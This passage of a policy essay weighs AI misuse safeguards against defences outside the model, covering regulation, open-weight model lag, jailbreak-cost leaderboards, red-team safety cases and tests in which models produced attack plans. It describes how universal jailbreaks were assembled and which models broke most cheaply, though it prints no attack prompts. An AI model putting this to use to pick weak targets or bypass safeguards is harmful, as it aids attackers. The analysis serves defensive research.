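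A federal minimum could also become a maximum if it overrode stronger state laws. A Senate draft from September would have required developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would also have overridden state AI laws. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that states should keep full authority until Congress has put a strong federal system into effect, and that complying with federal rules shouldn't make a company immune to state lawsuits. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The companies would prefer to follow one set of rules, but a weak federal standard that replaced several state laws could easily reduce protection.

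### Objections and replies

A law can require a method that soon becomes out of date. If Congress had made Anthropic's early 2025 classifiers compulsory, developers might still be running them, although Anthropic replaced them with a far cheaper design a year later. China's test has a similar weakness, because a developer can pass it by refusing a set of plain questions and still do badly against jailbreaks. Supporters of regulation can reply that a law should specify the result, such as how much effort a jailbreak must take, and leave the method to the developer, but that works only if someone can measure the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, warns that the evaluation methods and certified assessors such a law would rely on don't exist yet and will take years to build.

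Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in poor policies, while those that delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence for later laws. But even the SAFE AI Act, which its supporters present as urgent, would delay most of its measures for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, and given the speed of recent progress, those powers might matter more at first than the standards.

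Officials could also use emergency powers carelessly or for political reasons. In the Fable 5 case, the government used a tool designed for exports and disrupted access for Americans too. Amodei wants Congress to limit any power to block models to cases involving his four risks, and to include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Auditors may also become too friendly with the companies that pay them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether the auditors remain independent.

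Requirements burden small firms more because some compliance costs don't shrink with the company. A $2 million audit is 0.4% of revenue for a firm that earns $500 million, and 10% for one that earns $20 million. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes scaling requirements to a firm's importance and letting firms try out new systems under supervision. New York exempts companies below a $500 million revenue threshold from its main requirements, but the least protected model may come from one of those companies. A threshold based on training compute would cover a small firm with a very large model, though it would miss a growing number of dangerous models as the compute needed to train them falls. A hazard scale would handle this better because it is based on what the model can do.

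Foreign developers are harder to regulate. In the two-firm table, suppose A is American, B is abroad, and American law can bind only A. A earns 50, B earns 85, and the public loses $100 million. That loss is half of what it would be if neither firm had the safeguard, so the law does some good, but A has a strong argument for repealing it. A large market can reduce the problem by applying its rules to everyone who sells there, as the EU does. But customers in other countries could still use B's model without the safeguard unless their own governments acted too, which is why China's planned legislation matters well beyond China.

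Open-weight models are harder still to regulate, even when the developer is within reach. The EU exempts many open-source models from some of its duties, but not those that pose systemic risk, so a large one must meet the same standard as a hosted model before release. After that, a regulator can fine the developer but can't recall the copies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need for stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's approach. The obvious remedy is to have independent testers try to make the model harmful by fine-tuning it before anyone can download it, and to keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. A government can require this of developers in its own country, but neither it nor the developers who comply can do much about a model that someone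 abroad has already published.

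## The view that misuse will move elsewhere, so defences outside the model matter more

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been published, so some people conclude that it makes more sense to protect attackers' likely targets, such as hospital computers, or to control what attackers would need to buy, such as made-to-order DNA. Some also doubt that safeguards could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even if nobody could copy the model.

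### Why a model often can't tell what its answer is for

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known case for that doubt in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harmful part is the file, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

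An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for this, so better safeguards against them wouldn't help. The same is true of disinformation, because a model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist to present misleadingly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

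They extended the argument to biology, writing that information about making pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

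Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email. The two would also shift red-teaming towards finding out what attackers will soon be able to do and warning defenders, because they think someone can always misuse a model. They want outsiders to lead this work, since a company that turned its own model into an effective hacking tool would have to admit it was selling something it couldn't make safe.

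They allow a few exceptions. A model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, for example, because those are harmful whatever the user intends. They also think hosted models are easier to monitor, because an investigator can review an account's whole history or work backwards from an attack that has already happened.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply, accepts several of these points but objects to any blanket rule about where safeguards belong. Phishing is the best example for Narayanan and Kapoor because it is so hard to tell an email's purpose from its text. The purpose of a request for a working exploit against a particular browser is easier to tell, although a security engineer might send the same request. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about biology is also weaker now, because the UK AI Security Institute later found that a frontier model helped novices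 write virology protocols. That result covered only what the novices wrote.

### The weakest link

Even if most developers could judge requests well, an attacker would need only one model whose developer couldn't, or hadn't tried. This is the weakest-link argument. If several models are equally useful for an attack, and getting past the safeguards of model $i$ costs $c_i$, then the attacker pays

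$$\min_i c_i$$

which is the lowest of the costs and can be far below their average. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) supplies real numbers. In July the organisation estimated what an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
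| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $24. If the limits for the other three models are treated as exact, the average overall cost across the four models is about $7,090, but an attacker can choose Grok and pay $58. If Anthropic and OpenAI made their models twice as expensive to jailbreak, the average would rise to about $14,090 and the attacker would still pay $58. If instead xAI, the developer of Grok, improved its safeguards just enough to match Gemini's $300, the average would barely change, but the attacker would pay about five times as much. Raising the attacker's cost to $14,000 would require both xAI and Google to bring their safeguards up to that level.

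Equal usefulness is a strong assumption. If a successful attack is worth $V$ to the attacker, and model $i$ raises his chance of success by $p_i$, he should choose the model with the highest value of

$$p_i V - c_i$$

A hypothetical gang expects to extort $100,000 from a company. A cheap model raises its chance of success by 5 percentage points, which is worth $5,000, and costs $58 to jailbreak. The best model raises it by 30 points, worth $30,000, and costs $14,000 to jailbreak. The gang gains $4,942 with the cheap model and $16,000 with the best one, so it chooses the best one. If better safeguards double the cost of jailbreaking the best model to $28,000, the gain from using it falls to $2,000 and the gang switches to the cheap one. Misuse has moved, as the sceptics predict, but the gang's chance of success now rises by only 5 points instead of 30.

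The gang could also reuse the jailbreak. If it managed ten attacks before the developer noticed, the $28,000 would come to $2,800 per attack, and the best model would be attractive again. A terrorist who values success enormously would choose the most capable model he could afford, so the safeguard helps against him mainly if getting past it costs more than his budget.

For some attacks, a weaker model may be no use, however cheap it is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. On a test of building exploits for part of the Chrome browser, it completed 21% of the possible steps, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An attacker who needed the stronger model's skill would have had to get past Anthropic's access rules. That protection lasts until a model with weaker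 safeguards becomes equally capable.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the delay by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a general estimate in December 2025, using other groups' data. Epoch AI, a research group, has an index that combines many tests, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a version of it for cybersecurity. AISI ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and again for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate.

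| Source and date | Ability measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| AISI, 8 December 2026 | Hacking | Still about 4 to 7 months |

Raschka's figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures are measured from a closed model's public release, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

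The measured delay also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of roughly 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, and 4 to 6 months on public tests. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so those scores probably make open-weight models look closer than they are. For hacking, AISI measured a delay of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the delay shrank before it levelled off. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores behind Epoch's hacking estimate come from only a few tests.

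Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of an open-weight model catching up. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and restricts who can use it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. Moonshot had tried to limit Kimi's hacking ability, but the model refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run. So just under five months after Mythos 5 came out, an attacker could get similar help without having to defeat any safeguard. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and neither model could break into AISI's hardest one.

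Some open-weight models refuse openly harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but never refused to help develop an exploit when the request didn't state a malicious purpose. SaferAI, a nonprofit, got no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

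### Whether attackers actually switch

An attacker who could switch to another model won't necessarily do so. FAR.AI thinks that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. This seems likely, but FAR.AI tested models and didn't track any attackers.

Developers' threat reports show that some capable attackers use hosted models even though the developer may be watching. OpenAI has banned accounts belonging to state-backed hacking groups, and in 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI published a report on such groups' use of language models. These attackers may prefer hosted models because they are better, or their requests may look too ordinary to refuse, as in the phishing example. But a developer can see only its own service, so its reports can't show where a banned user went next, and nobody can write a similar report about copies of models running on private computers.

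The record of harm is also hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits an argument from earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. The argument relied on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Lambert considered as good at hacking as Mythos. More than a month after its release, there was little public sign of change. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, along with more reported hacks, in what people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Both periods are weak evidence of how much harm open-weight models cause, because defenders also find and disclose flaws, and public reports of a hack rarely identify the model used.

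The benefit of a safeguard depends on the share of blocked attackers who move to another model ($m$) and how useful that model is compared with the protected one ($u$). The share of the original help that still reaches attackers is $m \times u$. If 60% of them move to a model half as useful, 30% of the help still reaches them. If all of them move to an equally useful model, the safeguard does not reduce the help they get. Tests like CAISI's give a rough idea of $u$, which rises as open-weight models catch up, but nobody has a good estimate of $m$.

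The leading developers may also raise $u$ by accident, since researchers found in 2026 that harmless outputs from protected models can help restore dangerous abilities in open-weight models.

### Defences outside the model

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, after governments had begun to consider stricter control of AI companies. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI doesn't depend on a scarce physical material in this way. They conclude that restricting access can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most, and that trying to delay it longer would lead governments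 towards licensing models and limiting what researchers may publish.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main precedent is the internet. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, software companies improved their products, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Automated programs have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful, and that at one point 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. They expect AI to put poorly defended places at real risk, including schools, hospitals and power grids.

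The equivalent in biology is to make the physical steps of an attack harder. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic code would probably order pieces of DNA from a company. Companies that screen orders compare them with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping. Governments can also track other dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to attempt the early stages of an attack to find gaps in these controls. Public health measures help if the controls fail. Faster detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine would also save lives in a natural epidemic, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

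The weakest-link argument applies to these defences as well. If nine DNA companies screen their orders and a tenth doesn't, an attacker will order from the tenth. Similarly, a hacker will look for the hospital that hasn't updated its software. But a biological attack has several steps and the attacker has to succeed at all of them, whereas he needs only one model that will help.

These defences also shift the cost to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their 2024 essay and think that developers have a moral duty to pay part of it, but they know of no legal way to make developers pay. Their later essay gives a reason why governments have done so little. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, while resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government isn't good at.

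### The adaptation buffer

Many supporters of safeguards accept most of this but still want strong ones on the best models, because safeguards give defenders more time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, makes this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of building a model with a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly once somebody has done it. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Controls would have to become more and more invasive and would still fail.

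The adaptation buffer is the period before that happens, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can keep the most capable models closed for longer, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous abilities before they appear. A rough formula shows how these combine. If a defence takes $D$ months to put in place, open-weight models are $L$ months behind, and defenders start $F$ months before the ability first appears, then people are unprotected for

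$$D - L - F$$

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its old software. If it starts when a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking ability, and open-weight models are five months behind, it is vulnerable for 13 months. If it had started six months earlier, the figure would be seven. If the closed model had no effective safeguards, attackers could use it immediately, and the group that started on time would be vulnerable for all 18.

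So a buffer of a few months helps even when it is too short, provided that somebody starts work on defences. If the hospital group waits for the first attack, the buffer only postpones the harm. The buffer also ends early if any equally capable hosted model has weak safeguards, or if someone steals the weights of a protected one. Toner's argument therefore also depends on the least protected model, but only among the few that have the dangerous ability.

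Toner's list of uses for the time includes teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will face, building the best models' skills into widely used security software before attackers get them, and planning for recovery from a large attack. For biology, it includes order screening, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and vaccines, and disease monitoring. Some of these take years, much longer than any estimate of the current lag, so they have to begin before the dangerous ability appears. Toner thought the warning had already arrived for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had said its own models were close to giving meaningful help.

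Cybersecurity defenders are using part of the available time. Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws, and OpenAI has funded defensive work. Kapoor and Narayanan consider both efforts important but insufficient, because most schools, hospitals and small businesses still lack the capacity to defend themselves. Lambert thinks more people and money are going into repairs, and he sees a report that emergency response teams were overstretched in October as a sign that the system is working. That reading is generous, because overstretched teams may also be falling behind.

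Published security fixes can help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases of Firefox, the model turned the fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get a victim to visit a malicious website. But if such attacks are possible against a browser that updates itself, software that a hospital updates twice a year is in much more danger. Defenders need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, as well as find more flaws.

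There is less sign of progress in biology. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening of DNA orders among the things governments should do, and they describe the official response on resilience in general as underwhelming. If they are right, the safeguards on leading models are delaying misuse, but almost nobody is using that time to work on the defences that take longest to build.

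The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access may help in the short run, and Toner opposes trying to restrict access indefinitely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to changing what models can do. They disagree mainly about what further spending and new laws should focus on, which depends largely on how many attackers would switch to other models.

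### Evidence that would settle it

Developers could measure part of this by converting the payment details of users banned for serious misuse into codes that hide those details, then checking whether the same codes appear at other companies. They should include only accounts that human reviewers judged malicious, since honest users also go elsewhere when a safeguard wrongly blocks them. If most of the banned users reappeared on services with weaker safeguards and made progress there, the sceptics would be largely right about hosted models.

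Such records would not show whether someone had given up or had moved to a private copy of an open-weight model. Police and security firms could fill some of that gap by recording which models they find on seized computers and in evidence left by attacks. Cloud companies could report cases in which customers used open-weight models for crime.

Two sudden changes in 2026 could also be used to test whether attackers switch easily between developers' models. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks in June, and in August it removed most of Fable 5's blocks on biology. If attackers do switch easily, other developers' classifiers should have flagged more hacking requests from new accounts in June, and perhaps slightly fewer biology requests after August. The companies probably still have the data to check this.

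Researchers could also estimate $u$ directly by giving three groups of volunteers a difficult but harmless task that resembles part of an attack. One group would use the best open-weight model, another a leading hosted model with its safeguards on, and the third the same hosted model with its safeguards off. If the open-weight group did as well as the third group, safeguards on the hosted model would no longer be delaying that kind of attack.

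## How strong safeguards are, and how anyone can tell

An attacker has little reason to switch models if the first one is easy to break. The share of harmful requests a model refuses is a poor measure of how easy it is to break. A model might refuse 99% of them, but an attacker who knows how to get the other 1% answered can do so repeatedly. The time, skill or money an attack takes is a better measure, and the only way to find it is to attack the model.

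### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, and against whom. For example, a policy that forbids users to plan cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from getting help with cyberattacks. Second, the developer lists its safeguards, including those that stop users from getting harmful answers and those that keep dangerous people off the service. The list should also cover upkeep, such as looking for new jailbreaks.

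Next, the developer collects evidence that the safeguards work. It can use red-teaming, a fixed set of test requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it. Because new jailbreaks appear after release, the developer also plans when to test again. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, ideally shows its reasoning to outside reviewers, and publishes a version of that reasoning without the sensitive details.

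These steps don't settle how much protection is enough. A developer whose stated requirement was weak could follow all five and still release a model that a red team had broken in an afternoon.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to connect red-team results to an amount of harm. They imagine a developer whose chatbot would really help a "novice", someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count it as an attempt if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

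The developer asks specialists to write the requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers despite the safeguards, and the developer tracks how many requests each of them completes over the hours they work. Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the test system doesn't enforce them. Instead, it notifies red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their total. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

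The estimate is cautious only if the red team is at least as good as the novices. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them more for succeeding, and make sure they own no shares in the company. The red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often can't do. They can also use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks for sale.

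The developer then puts the result into a formula for the expected damage in a year:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how long novices keep trying, and $p(t)$ is the chance that someone who spends time $t$ succeeds. The developer calculates $R$ for a world without its chatbot and for a world with it. The difference is the risk the chatbot adds.

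Safeguards affect this only by using up the novice's time. If getting the same answers takes an extra time $E$ because of the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}(t + E) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(t)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten novices a year try to cause a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. The red team needs an extra month to get the answers that an unprotected model would have given during a month's work, so the safeguards double the time the work takes. At that rate, a novice who gives up after eight months has got only as far as he would have in four months without safeguards.

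| Time before giving up | Novices | Chance of success with no chatbot | With an unprotected chatbot | With safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 months | 7 | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 months | 2 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 months | 1 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected disasters per year | | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.074 |

The unprotected chatbot adds 0.22 disasters a year, or $2.2 billion of expected damage. With safeguards, it adds 0.044, or $440 million. If the developer's limit is $500 million, it can release the model.

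But red-teaming measured only the delay, and experts had to guess everything else. If twenty novices try instead of ten, the added damage is $880 million and the AI model fails, although its safeguards are just as strong. The safeguards remove 80% of the added risk in both cases, so that percentage is probably more trustworthy than the dollar figure. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and accept that some of its assumptions are false, but they think an uncertain estimate is better than none. They also warn against choosing the most pessimistic value for every unknown, because repeated false alarms would burden a developer needlessly.

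If someone published a universal jailbreak for the model in the example, most of the delay would disappear and the risk would climb back towards that of the unprotected chatbot, though gradually, because novices would still have to do the rest of the work. In a simulation with example settings, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. Their hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after release and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict the model within a month of any warning, so it would act before the risk passed the limit.

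This works only for harms that take an attacker weeks. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about faster ones, which could easily include a cyberattack by an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their approach as one option among several. A developer might instead show that its model isn't capable enough to need safeguards, or use defences outside the model to lower the damage $D$ or the chance of success.

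### FAR.AI's leaderboard

A safety case takes a lot of expert judgement and covers one model. The dollar estimates on FAR.AI's leaderboard are rougher, but anyone can use them to compare models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how the estimates were made.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, each of which can be used with any harmful request. Software combined techniques at random to make 1,000 of these, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. They also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are technical questions with little or no legitimate use, and half are simpler questions with an obviously harmful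 aim.

Testing every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the researchers worked in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests from a field, and dropped it for that field if it worked on fewer than half. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and again dropped any that worked on fewer than half. In the last round they used the full set of 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that field if it worked on at least 75% of them.

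| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The red-teamer didn't tailor the 500 attacks to any model, yet more than three quarters of them worked on Grok. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on the models they replaced, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

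The cost in the last column is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That is the same as the cost of testing one attack divided by the share of attacks that work. The figures for Grok imply a cost of about $3.65 per attack, and 6.3% of the random attacks worked:

$$\frac{\$3.65}{0.063} \approx \$58$$

For Gemini, the equivalent figures are about $5 and 1.8%. The difference between the two models therefore comes mostly from how often attacks work rather than from the price of using the model.

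This average is a bit too simple, because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure that it is reliable. Some of the 63 that worked on Grok may also be slight variations on one idea, which makes them harder to come across than 63 unrelated ones scattered through the pool. An appendix to the report corrects for this:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per try} \times \text{attacks examined} \times \text{tries per attack}$$

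The imagined attacker first tries each attack on eight requests, then runs about 100 tries on the promising ones. Near-copies of an attack each count as less than a full success, so the attacker has to examine more attacks to find one that works. On this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206 in the four fields where FAR.AI found any, and one for Gemini costs between $307 and $581. Grok's figure for cyberattacks rises from $24 to $206. An attacker who skipped the eight-request check would pay several times more. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the researchers tried.

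When no attack works, there is nothing to divide by, so FAR.AI calculates a minimum instead. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share that works could still be above zero. But if it were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be only about 5%:

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

One can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below 0.3%, and that an attacker would have to try more than 333 such attacks on average. FAR.AI's version of this calculation gives a minimum cost of about $14,200. That minimum applies only to attacks assembled from the same 67 techniques. Someone who invents a new technique might spend much less, or might never succeed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same minimum, so the leaderboard can't show which is harder to break.

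### Why biology looks different

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5. The expert-guided attacks had produced ten on the earlier Grok 4.3. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse, so its developer had evidently fixed only the biology problem.

Filters that check a request before the model answers are probably part of the explanation. Timm and colleagues also sent all their requests without any jailbreak, and the filters stopped at least 80% of the biology requests on every model. They stopped every cyberattack request to Claude Fable 5 and most of those to GPT-5.6 Sol, but none to Gemini or Grok. Models can also be protected in other ways. The filters stopped almost none of the plain requests about chemical weapons sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still withstood every attack on that topic.

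Grading errors also make the clean result in biology less certain. Three automated graders decided whether each answer was useful, on topic and detailed enough to count. People on the FAR.AI team checked 600 answers and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the harmless ones as successes and missed about 24% of the harmful ones, including a third of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that got a harmful answer every time would score about 67%, which is below the 75% pass mark. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass. But FAR.AI could have overlooked some universal jailbreaks in biology. It is less likely to have done so in cybersecurity, where the graders missed only 11% of harmful answers.

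### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used these attacks to define its Minimal Standard, which requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards. No known or easily discovered attack of these kinds should reliably get the model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Competitors already run defences that stop such attacks, so a developer whose model fails can't claim that nobody knows how to stop them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

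FAR.AI deliberately made its test easy to pass. The test leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are expensive but work best on well-protected models. It covers only written conversations, although people increasingly use models as agents. It also doesn't check whether dangerous answers are correct.

Because the standard is published, developers could also train a model to resist its 67 techniques without making it much safer against others. FAR.AI plans to update the list and hasn't published the full details of the attacks, which should help. But it gave the frontier companies an unredacted report before publication to let them make repairs, so the July results may already be out of date.

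### What skilled attackers find

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having its experts invent and adapt attacks, which is harder to withstand than a fixed list. It compared two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. With the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find a publicly known weakness and use it to get answers about biological misuse. Getting such answers from the later model took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

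That is about a 40-fold improvement, but seven hours is still only a day's work. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. If he took 20 times as long, the jailbreak would take him 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The novice in the worked example above was willing to spend eight months, so that would hardly discourage him. Safeguards of that strength therefore prevent much harm only if the developer notices the jailbreak and closes it, or bans the account, before the novice has all the answers he needs.

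Once the institute's experts had a universal jailbreak, the model's answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards. Strong models generally lose little of their ability when jailbroken, according to research that Timm and colleagues cite. Whoever writes a safety case should therefore assume that an attacker who gets through has full use of the model.

The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them, and found that more capable models weren't noticeably better protected. The correlation was very weak, with differences in capability accounting for less than a tenth of the differences in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). A capable model can even be easier to attack if the classifier guarding it is much weaker than the model.

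Apart from one software fault, Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers withstood 3,000 hours of red-teaming, which seems more encouraging than the institute's seven-hour result. By the reasoning behind FAR.AI's minimum, red-teamers like those Anthropic used would need more than 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The institute doesn't name the model that took seven hours, so the two results may concern different safeguards. But the institute's team also does this work professionally, and an average over hundreds of less practised people gives little idea of what the best attacker can do.

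Safeguards have improved since then. Anthropic began using its classifiers on a public model in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection that July. Timm and colleagues write that, in recent tests by their own team and others, these companies' current safeguards were much stronger than the early versions but still imperfect. They credit more than a year of repeated testing and repair.

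### Newer tests

In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by posing as ordinary users. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November, says the tests produced viable attack plans. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), which relies on GAO's summary, two of the services gave information for building a bomb and the other two for attacking the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours.

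GAO's results are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that the Claude and GPT models withstood its attacks. GAO needed only one usable plan from each service, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a field. The GAO tests also predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they didn't involve biological weapons, for which developers have built their strongest safeguards. Still, the GAO tests suggest that a model can pass a test for universal jailbreaks and yet help somebody plan a single attack.

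Cisco, which sells security products, tried to get information about biological weapons from 15 models made by five American companies. The Next Web reports that between 8% and 88% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Even 8% is high for an area that developers defend well, but an attack can count as a success even if the answer contains only information that is easy to look up. Cisco recommends that developers publish success rates for each type of attack whenever they release a model. Those rates would at least show weaknesses that an average hides.

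The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In its tests of November's new models, the chance for biological misuse was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical misuse, it was 1.4% and 5.7%, respectively.

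Even these small chances add up over repeated attempts. With 50 independent attempts, someone would have about a 77% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at least once, and about a 96% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's, unless the developer banned them first.

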